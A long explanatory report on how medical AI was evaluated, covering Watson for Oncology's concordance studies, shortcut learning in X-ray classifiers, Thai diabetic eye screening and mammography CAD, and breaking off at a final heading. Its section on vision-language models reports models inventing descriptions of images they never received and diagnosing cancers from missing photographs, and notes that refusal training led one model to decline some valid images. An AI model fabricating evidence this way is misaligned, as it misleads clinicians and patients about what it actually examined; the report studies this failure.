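Some customers wanted more from the system than agreement. Vincent The, whose company was working to introduce it in the Netherlands, told STAT that he wanted to know whether it "will challenge us in our thinking", not whether it matched doctors or guidelines. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, staff adapted the system to local practice, which should raise agreement. But the programme's manager said the doctors had little interest in getting back the guidance they had just taught it.

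Agreement also depends on which drugs are available and who pays for them. After South Korea's national insurance began to cover biologic drugs for advanced colorectal cancer, doctors started to use them, but Watson continued to favour older chemotherapy. Agreement in metastatic disease fell from 64.2% to 20.3%, according to Wu and colleagues. The low score here reflected a real fault, because the system was out of date. Mark Kris, Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, said that the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had once changed within a week, and that the system could not "turn around on a dime like that".

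Agreement could also be low because Watson lacked local treatments, such as two drugs that doctors in China often used for lung cancer. The researchers estimated that adding both drugs to the system would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%. This change would not have made the system any better at judging which patients needed which kind of treatment.

A system can give dangerous advice even when its agreement score is high and fairly measured. For example, three systems could each advise on 100 patients, agree with the tumour board on 90 of them, and differ from one another only in the other ten cases.

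| System | Advice in the ten disagreements | Deaths if doctors follow it, compared with the board's plan |
|---|---|---|
| A | An equally good treatment | No change |
| B | A better treatment that saves two of the ten | 2 fewer |
| C | A drug that kills three of the ten | 3 more |

All three systems have 90% concordance. If a hospital followed system C's advice for 1,000 similar patients, 30 more of them would die. To tell the systems apart, someone would have to examine the disagreements or find out what happened to the patients.

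Real disagreements involved both serious and minor errors. Zhou and colleagues describe a Chinese patient with lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended standard chemotherapy and radiotherapy, which could have made the tuberculosis spread and quickly killed the patient. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first. In another case, Watson ruled out a common drug combination because of one poor kidney test. The doctors repeated the test a week later, got a better result, and gave the drugs.

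Expert doctors can catch such errors, but they need advice the least. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to Scientific American. These doctors were deferring to the system, so their agreement with it is not evidence that it helped patients. It may well have helped, since general doctors would otherwise have chosen the treatments on their own.

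In the Manipal study, agreement was generally lower for older patients than for those under 45. Older patients are more likely to have other illnesses that complicate treatment, so high average agreement may be an especially poor guide to the cases where doctors most want help.

### What IBM's own documents said

STAT obtained slide presentations from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health. The slides described the system's recommendations as "often inaccurate" and attributed this largely to its training. They also noted that Memorial Sloan Kettering's advice sometimes departed from national guidelines.

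Customers had complained too. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told IBM executives that the product was "a piece of s—" and that the hospital could not use it for most cases. "We bought it for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision," the doctor said. In the same month as Norden's first presentation, the general manager of Watson Health told reporters that doctors would revolt if she took the system away.

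In one presentation, Norden said that IBM's concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". His criticism is especially credible because he co-authored the Manipal paper, as one of four current or former IBM employees among its 11 authors. He also warned that a rigorous study then "could be embarrassing at best", because IBM was already selling the system around the world.

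Norden publicly argued that IBM did not need a clinical trial before selling the system, just as nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes, because their value is obvious. The comparison is weak because parachutes make a huge difference, while a system that usually recommends what doctors would have chosen anyway can make only a modest difference to most patients. Researchers need a careful trial to detect a benefit of that size, or a harm.

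In one example from the presentations, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug's label warns that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the case was part of IBM's testing and that the patient was not real. If so, the example shows that Watson could produce dangerous advice, but not that it gave such advice for a real patient.

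IBM replied that it had improved the system through 11 software releases in the past year and added national guidelines for several cancers. Memorial Sloan Kettering said the system provided safe options, that the criticism reflected a robust development process, and that treatment decisions still required a doctor. STAT found no mention of patient harm in the documents, but this is only partly reassuring because studies that count agreement would not detect harm.

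### MD Anderson's separate project

Many accounts of Watson's failure also mention the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent $62.1 million on an IBM system that it later abandoned, according to The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017). That system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was a different product from Watson for Oncology. MD Anderson wanted it to read patient records and medical literature and help community oncologists provide the same level of care as MD Anderson's own specialists.

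MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012 and extended it 12 times, CIO reported. Almost $40 million went to IBM and more than $21 million to the consulting firm PwC. The project began with one group of blood disorders, then added five types of leukaemia eight months later and lung cancer after that. In 2016 the hospital replaced its patient records system, and nobody updated the adviser to work with the new one. IBM stopped supporting the pilot that September.

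Lynda Chin, who led the project before she left MD Anderson, said her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to handle the abbreviations, errors and shorthand in medical records. She also thought that a single hospital had too few patients to show which treatments suited which people. She said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients was "still not a very big number".

MD Anderson told Forbes that it had put the project on hold to seek competitive bids and see how the industry had progressed, according to Becker's Hospital Review. IBM called the project a success and said that the adviser's recommendations had agreed with experts 90% of the time. But high concordance was evidently not enough to make the system usable, since IBM had also agreed with the university that it was not ready for clinical use and that doctors must not use it to treat patients.

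The University of Texas auditors examined contracts and purchasing. They found that MD Anderson had not followed the required procedures and had paid contractors whether or not they finished the original work. The audit is often taken as proof that the technology did not work, but the auditors said their results were not an opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities, which an outside consultant was reviewing separately.

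### Did anyone measure patients' outcomes?

In an American study of 88 breast cancer patients, included in the review by Wu and colleagues, oncologists chose treatments with and without Watson. Using it raised agreement with Watson from 62.5% to 87.9% among oncologists with little experience of breast cancer, while agreement among breast cancer experts stayed at 80.8%. Watson could therefore change less experienced doctors' decisions, but agreement cannot establish whether Watson was right, and so whether those decisions improved. Agreement is a proxy outcome, like the expert ratings that researchers now use in trials of language models.

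Three Chinese studies found better survival among patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported that stomach cancer patients whose treatment matched lived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* covered 250 patients, and the third study covered 175.

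These large differences do not show that Watson's advice helped, because the researchers did not assign treatments at random. Doctors are more likely to depart from standard treatment when a patient is old, frail or very ill, and such patients tend to die sooner whatever treatment they get. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for the study of 175 patients, in which advanced cancer was linked to both lower agreement and shorter survival. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that researchers recorded, such as the stage of the cancer. None of the three studies compared patients whose doctors consulted Watson with patients whose doctors did not, which is the comparison a hospital would need when deciding whether to buy the system.

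IBM said in 2017 that it was pursuing studies of how the system affected doctors and patients, but it had not completed any. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which made it a new company called Merative. None of the 26 studies in the 2026 review was a randomised trial. The reviewers searched for studies of agreement or accuracy, so they could have missed a trial that measured only patients' health. If such a trial exists, it does not appear to have been used as evidence for Watson for Oncology.

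## How can a medical image classifier be right for the wrong reasons?

A medical image classifier's answers are easier to check than Watson's advice was, because good oncologists disagree about treatment, while a radiologist can usually tell whether a lung has collapsed. But a classifier can give the right answer without detecting the disease. It may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as the lettering that one hospital puts on its X-rays.

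### How a network learns a shortcut

The image classifiers of the 2010s were mostly convolutional neural networks. These pass an image's pixel values through many layers of adjustable weights and produce a probability for each diagnosis. Training repeats a few steps:

1. The network takes a scan and produces a probability, such as 30% for pneumonia.
2. A formula measures how far that probability is from the label, which here says that the patient has pneumonia.
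3. The training software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it.
4. The software moves on to the next scans, and continues until the error stops falling.

The label applies to the whole image and does not indicate where the pneumonia is, so training strengthens any pattern that reduces the error. Pneumonia appears as cloudy patches that vary from patient to patient, while the letter marking a patient's left side looks much the same on every X-ray from one hospital. If that hospital has more pneumonia than the others in the data, the letter helps predict pneumonia and is easier to learn than the patches.

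Testing the network on held-back scans from the same hospitals does not reveal this shortcut, because the letter predicts pneumonia just as well in those scans. The winter search terms in Google Flu Trends passed their test for the same reason.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how much a network could gain from such clues. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's network. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images:

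| | Mount Sinai | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays labelled as pneumonia | 14,515 | 1,353 |
| Other X-rays | 27,881 | 110,767 |

Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher pneumonia score than every NIH image. In a random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so the program ranks them correctly. There is a 25% chance that both come from the same hospital, in which case the program is right half the time. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25 ÷ 2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this rule on their test images.

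A network could easily apply the rule. When the team trained one to name the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. They also trained a network to detect pneumonia on images from both hospitals, and its AUC depended heavily on how they grouped the test images:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
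| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (external validation) | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.815 in Indiana, which was no worse than its score at either of the hospitals whose images it was trained on. It scored 0.931 on the pooled test because telling the two hospitals apart raised its score, which doesn't help a doctor whose patients are all at one of them. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore doesn't show that the network did worse at a new hospital, although people usually cite it as evidence of that.

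The researchers tested this explanation by building sets of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varying only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test images. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score on its own test images rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because the team changed the suspected cause and kept everything else the same.

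The Indiana score is imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. The three sites also labelled their images differently. Networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than on their own test images.

### Chest drains

External validation can expose a shortcut that works only at certain hospitals, but it is much less useful for detecting one that works everywhere. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found a likely example of the second kind in a network trained on the NIH images to recognise 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax by inserting a tube to drain the air from the chest, and the network probably used the tube as a sign of the condition.

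A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, and the positive predictive values were 0.90 and 0.60. Because 80% of the cases had drains, the overall AUC still looked good, at 0.87.

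A patient with a chest drain has already been diagnosed and treated. The network was worst at finding patients with untreated collapsed lungs, who most needed an alert because the condition can kill. Testing it at another hospital might not have revealed the problem, because doctors there use drains too.

The gap between the two groups does not prove that the network relied on the drains. The collapsed lungs without drains may have been smaller and harder to see, or their labels may have been less accurate. Software had extracted the labels from written reports, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images labelled as positive were taken after treatment. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. In two datasets, it found that networks were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present,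 even in patients whose lungs had not collapsed.

### The rush to detect COVID-19

In 2020 many teams tried to detect COVID-19 from chest images. They needed data quickly, so some took their positive images from one public collection and their negative images from another. This is an extreme form of the Mount Sinai problem, because anything that identifies the collection also reveals the diagnosis.

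In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks relied on shortcuts such as text markers outside the lungs, and they did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. The researchers also warned that good results at a new hospital would not rule out a shortcut, since some shortcuts work there too.

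Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed the wider literature in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*. They identified 2,212 studies from roughly the first nine months of 2020 and kept 415 after an initial screening. Only 62 of these passed a quality check, and the reviewers judged that flawed methods or biased data made all of the models unfit for clinical use.

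Some teams used X-rays of children aged one to five as examples of patients without COVID-19. A network could score well on such data by telling children from adults. Others merged public collections that contained copies of the same images, so an image could end up in both the training and test sets. These faults made the published scores uninformative, but they do not show that a useful detector was impossible to build. The review covers only the early models.

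### Models that answer without the image

Frontier models that accept images also receive a written question, so the shortcut can be in the question's wording. The simplest way to check is to ask the same question without the image.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks named after medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question combines a short description of a patient with one or more images. The team also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Guessing would score 20% on these. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the images.

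| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM, image essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 → 74.9 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 → 68.9 | 66.9 → 37.3 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

A high score without images is not always a fault in the model. Doctors also use a patient's history, and a good description may be enough for a diagnosis. The JAMA results show that the benchmark is a poor test of image reading, regardless of the models' abilities. The last column is more troubling because the text should not have helped. GPT-4o's 3.4% is arguably the best result there, since the model usually declined to answer.

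The researchers then replaced all four wrong options in these questions with answers from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 20%, which is what guessing would produce. The clue must have been in the original options. With the image, its score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, so GPT-5 was also getting information from the images.

Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0% without the image but raised it from 66.3% to 70.9% with the image. These results support Gu and colleagues' claim that models "flip answers under trivial prompt changes" mainly when the image is missing. More seriously, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% on 40 questions when the team replaced each image with one that matched a different option. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, but a model that read both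 equally well would have changed its answer to match the new image.

The models' explanations were not a reliable check either. Gu and colleagues found that models sometimes gave correct answers with invented reasons, including descriptions of features in images they had never received. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made most models less accurate on the questions tested.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour in GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across six medical and general benchmarks, the models they tested kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe medical images without attaching them, it often diagnosed serious conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the model might report a cancer instead of asking for the picture.

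The team also took a small language model that could not process images and trained it on questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same source, so its score is better evidence about the benchmark than about the frontier models. A hospital choosing a system by its ReXVQA score could have bought one that cannot process images.

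Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this removed 77% of the questions and cut GPT-5.1's score from 61.5% to 15.4%. But the filter removes too much, because it also deletes questions that a model answers correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The remaining questions tend to have wording that suggests a wrong answer, which is probably why GPT-5.1 did worse than guessing. The researchers use the filtered scores only to compare the models.

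### Why training allows this

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a mathematical reason why a model may learn to ignore images. Training minimises a loss, which measures how much probability the model failed to give to the correct answers. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that sees only the question:

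loss without the image − loss with the image = I(answer; image | question)

The right-hand side is the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a question with a certain wording is "yes" half of the time, and the image always determines the answer. Ignoring the image then adds one bit to the loss per question. If the answer is "yes" 95% of the time, ignoring the image adds only about 0.29 bits. The more predictable the answers are from the questions, the less a model reduces its training loss by learning to use the image.

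Training data rarely include questions with missing or mismatched images, so a model isn't trained to decline to answer them. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples, with a refusal as the correct response. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of blank or wrong images that the model treated as valid evidence fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But one model, trained four times, also refused to answer about 4–25% of questions with the correct image.

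Models with similar total scores can differ greatly in how much they depend on the text. *PathoJev* (2026) describes a pathology model in two sizes, which scored 94.6% and 95.1% on the PathVQA benchmark. Without the images, the smaller version scored 62.1% and the larger one 86.2%. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which used 298 radiology questions, did not test models without the images and lists this as a limitation. Some of its questions were also searchable online.

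### Have newer models solved the problem?

Developers have since replaced the models that Gu and colleagues tested, so those scores may no longer apply. The team found that performance under its stress tests improved modestly from one generation to the next. Results from later models suggest that the crudest failure has become rarer but a subtler one persists.

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026), Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They used editing software to replace only the lesion, such as a polyp in the bowel, with matching tissue, leaving the rest of the image intact. They also made a control version of each image by editing an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaving the lesion alone. Then they asked the models whether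 the lesion was present. Without the control, a model that had only detected the editing might seem to have detected that the lesion was gone.

The models were right on 83–89% of the original images, but they still reported a lesion on 41–62% of the images from which the researchers had erased it. By comparison, they reported one on 9–31% of ordinary images without a lesion. None of the models reported a lesion on a blank image.

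Some of those answers may have been reasonable, because erasing a lesion can leave traces of it or other signs of disease. Specialists therefore checked a sample of the erased images. On 20 that they accepted, the nine models still reported the lesion 43% of the time (uncertainty range 32% to 56%). The sample is small, but leftover traces are unlikely to explain the whole result.

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images, and it falsely detected only 9.6% of the erased lesions. But the training did not improve its performance on unedited images, the kind doctors use, when it was tested on 103 pairs of colonoscopy images. Each pair came from one patient and had a polyp in only one of the images. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on pairs from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data.

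### Shortcuts or harder cases?

A classifier's score can also fall in a new setting because the cases there are harder, even if it doesn't rely on a shortcut. In the hip fracture data that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, a network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

A rise or fall in a network's performance on external data is not enough to show what it has learned. Performance can rise because the cases are easier. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* reports that a network's AUC rose by 5–11% on outside images, because human readers agreed about more of them. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, a model's AUC on standard X-rays fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger, more recent set of images. Vaccination and disease severity had changed by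 then, so a shortcut is only one possible cause of the fall.

The same uncertainty affects a large comparison in dermatology, *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026). Jiang, Kim and colleagues tested five models on three public collections of skin photographs and on samples from 5,811 hospital cases. A model counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among its first three suggestions. The table shows the best commercial model and the best freely available one.

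| Images | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DermNet (public) | 42.3% | 26.6% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (public) | 32.4% | 20.0% |
| SCIN (public) | 48.6% | 39.5% |
| Hospital photographs only | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Hospital photographs and referral notes | 38.9% | 28.8% |

The study's summary compares GPT-4.1's 42% on public images with its 25% in the hospital, but the size of the drop depends on which public collection is the baseline. The hospital's dermatologists would also have had the referring doctor's notes, and when GPT-4.1 was given them, it came close to its DermNet score. Even when the notes suggested no diagnosis, adding them turned about a third of GPT-4.1's correct answers from the photographs into wrong ones, although it corrected a larger number of wrong answers.

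Harder cases probably account for much of the fall in scores. Severe conditions made up 44% of the hospital cases and about 19% of the public ones, and the hospital photographs had uneven lighting, distracting backgrounds and several lesions at once. But severity cannot be the whole explanation, because MedGemma did about as well on severe cases as on mild ones and its score also fell sharply. Dermatologists who reviewed the freely available models' answers found that the wrong ones tended to describe the skin vaguely, which suggests that the models had missed important visual details.

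None of this shows that the dermatology models relied on a shortcut. To find one, researchers would have to change a suspected clue without changing the disease, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia rates. They could measure how much harder the hospital cases were by asking dermatologists to diagnose both sets from the photographs alone. If the dermatologists' scores fell as much as the models' did, difficulty would be the better explanation.

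## What happened when accurate image-reading software entered working clinics?

A classifier that recognises a disease without relying on shortcuts can still be of little use in a clinic. Nurses may be unable to take photographs that it accepts, or doctors may stop using it. Soon after Google's model for diabetic eye disease left the laboratory, nurses had trouble taking photographs that it would accept.

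### Google's test on readable photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Screening programmes photograph the retina and have someone check the pictures for signs such as leaking vessels. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a convolutional network to do the checking, using 128,175 photographs graded by 54 US ophthalmologists and senior trainees.

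The team tested the network on two other collections of photographs, EyePACS-1 from American screening sites and Messidor-2 from three French hospitals. The network had to detect "referable" disease, meaning moderate or worse retinopathy or signs of swelling near the centre of the retina. The team compared its results with the majority view of at least seven ophthalmologists. The AUC was 0.991 on the American photographs and 0.990 on the French ones.

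The researchers also reported two thresholds. The table shows the American results. Its last three rows were calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity and the share of photographs that showed referable disease (7.8%).

| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.3% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 98.1% | 93.4% |
| Missed cases per 1,000 photographs | about 8 | about 2 |
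| False alarms per 1,000 photographs | about 18 | about 61 |
| Positive predictive value | about 80% | about 55% |

These are excellent results, and the test was fairly realistic. Staff had taken the American photographs during routine care, using several makes of camera. However, the ophthalmologists considered only 88.4% of them fully gradable, and the accuracy figures exclude the rest, even though a clinic would still have to assess those patients. Gulshan and colleagues wrote that further research had to establish whether using the algorithm in clinics was feasible and would improve care.

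### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images to a specialist elsewhere, often in batches covering several weeks. Replies typically took another week or two, and the whole process could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

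In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when 11 Thai clinics began to use the eye-screening system. Over eight months, they regularly visited the clinics to interview nurses and watch them screen patients. Many nurses had looked forward to the system. They could usually tell that an eye was abnormal but not how severe the disease was, and they hoped to learn from the software. Some also wanted it to back up their judgement in front of doctors, who one nurse said "don't believe us."

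The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had designed it to reject images below a certain quality, because a blur or dark patch might hide signs of disease. But nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Some wasted time retaking or editing rejected images.

Under the original rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was a burden for patients who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work, and the nurses thought some of the trips were unnecessary. Suppose a clinic refers 200 of every 1,000 patients because of bad photographs, and 16 of those 200 (8%) have diabetic eye disease that needs treatment or closer follow-up. The other 184 make the trip without needing that care. Some of them may still need a specialist for another reason, such as a cataract, which can also spoil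 a photograph.

Like an alarm threshold, the quality rule involves a trade-off. A strict rule protects the system's accuracy on the photographs it accepts, but it sends more patients elsewhere. A published accuracy figure that covers only accepted photographs reflects the gain in accuracy but not the additional patients sent elsewhere.

Internet connections caused further delays, because the system had to upload each photograph to Google's servers. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

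In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the researchers changed the rules during the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's records, and only patients who needed an appointment had to travel. This was sensible, but it gave work back to the specialists, whose scarcity had been the reason for using the software. Michael Abramoff, whose company developed the first autonomous eye-screening device, told MIT Technology Review that a system should fit into a process where people discuss sources of uncertainty instead of just rejecting them.

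When the system worked, nurses could immediately identify patients with signs of disease and refer them more quickly. Beede described one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

### Good accuracy in the same country

The fieldwork ran alongside a prospective study of the system's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system found 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work. Specificity was 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists.

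The network therefore kept most of its accuracy on new patients in the setting where staff would use it, which many medical models have not done. The two Thai studies examined different parts of the screening process, so their findings do not conflict. One used interviews and observation, which could show why work at a clinic stalled but not how often the system was right. The other measured accuracy, and its headline figures did not cover how long patients waited or how many travelled unnecessarily. It reported that 31.5% of patients received a referral, a figure that combines referrals for eye disease, unreadable photographs and poor eyesight.

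The accuracy study also could not establish that the system saved specialists' time or patients' sight, because specialists checked every image as a safety measure and there was no comparison group of patients screened in the usual way. In their commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called the expected gains, such as more patients keeping their appointments, "implied but unproven". They also pointed out that Thailand's existing graders are not retina specialists, so a cheaper version of the programme that relied on them might be less accurate. Finding more disease would also not help patients who could not get treatment.

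### Computer-aided detection in mammography

American breast clinics had adopted image-reading software long before Google trained its network. This software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. The radiologist reads the images first, then turns on the marks and decides whether any deserve a second look. In principle this can only help, because a radiologist is not supposed to drop a suspicion just because the software didn't mark it.

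The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such system in 1998, largely on evidence from old mammograms. In *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000) examined the previous mammograms of 427 women whose cancers had been found at screening. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these mammograms had already warranted a recall. The software marked the cancer in 89 of the 115, or 77%. The researchers also found that 14 radiologists recalled no more women after they began using the software than before.

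In a study of old images, researchers concluded that CAD could potentially have prevented 77% of the misses. That figure holds only if a radiologist would have acted on every correct mark, which the study could not test because the images had already been read.

Insurance payments helped CAD spread. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for it in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Clinics could collect the fee whether or not CAD's marks helped them find more cancers.

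Two large studies then examined ordinary practice. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, used 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. Both teams checked which women received a cancer diagnosis within a year.

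| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, the rise in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance, unlike the fall in specificity. Specificity dropped from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The biopsy rate rose by 19.7%, but the number of cancers found hardly changed.

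Fenton's result rested on seven facilities that were using early software on film mammograms and were still getting used to it. Lehman's study largely addresses these limitations, since it covered newer digital images and many more readings with CAD. The extra false alarms had disappeared, but there was still no benefit. Neither study was a randomised trial, so differences between clinics or patients could have hidden a small gain. To reduce this problem, Lehman and colleagues also compared the same radiologists' readings with and without CAD. These radiologists were significantly less likely to catch a cancer when they used it.

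### Why a good reader and a good model can make a poor team

The number of false marks is part of the explanation. Suppose that five women in 1,000 have cancer, that a radiologist alone finds four of them, and that the software marks 77% of the cancers the radiologist misses. The software then marks a missed cancer in about 0.8 of every 1,000 women. If it also puts two false marks on the average mammogram, the radiologist must dismiss about 2,600 false marks for each missed cancer it marks. A radiologist who has learned that nearly all marks are false may well dismiss the correct ones too.

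Radiologists who take the marks more seriously follow up more of them, which leads to more recalls and biopsies. Radiologists may also come to treat an unmarked image as probably clear, and then look less carefully or dismiss a correct suspicion. This would explain why the radiologists in Lehman's study did worse with CAD, although the study did not observe how they reached their decisions.

Modern systems often give a probability instead of a mark, which should make their advice easier to weigh. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment in which professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI model's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

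The model alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. On average, the radiologists did no better with its predictions than without them, so they still did worse than the model alone. The predictions tended to help when the model's confidence was high and to hurt when it was low, and these effects offset each other on average. Having the clinical history did improve the radiologists' assessments.

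Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to how the radiologists combined the model's evidence with their own. The correct method, if the two sources are independent, is to multiply the odds of disease by the strength of each piece of evidence:

final odds = starting odds × strength of the radiologist's evidence × strength of the model's evidence

Strength here means how many times more likely the evidence is in a patient with the disease than in one without it. Suppose one patient in ten has the disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist's reading has a strength of 3 and the model's prediction a strength of 12. Multiplying the starting odds by both strengths gives 36 to 9, a probability of 80%. A radiologist who gave the model's prediction a strength of only 3.5 would arrive at about 54%, and might decide not to act.

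The radiologists gave the model too little weight relative to their own judgement. But they also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen, which can give it too much weight. A radiologist's judgement and a model's prediction may both be based on the same cloudy patch, in which case combining them as independent evidence counts the patch twice. Telling doctors to trust the software more would correct the underweighting but make the double counting worse.

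The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give each case to either a radiologist or the model than to both. That conclusion depends on the model, the task and how the radiologists received the model's advice. The experiment also used old cases, with no patient waiting for the result. Other arrangements may do better, and recent breast-screening trials have tested some on real patients.

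### When staff stop using the tool

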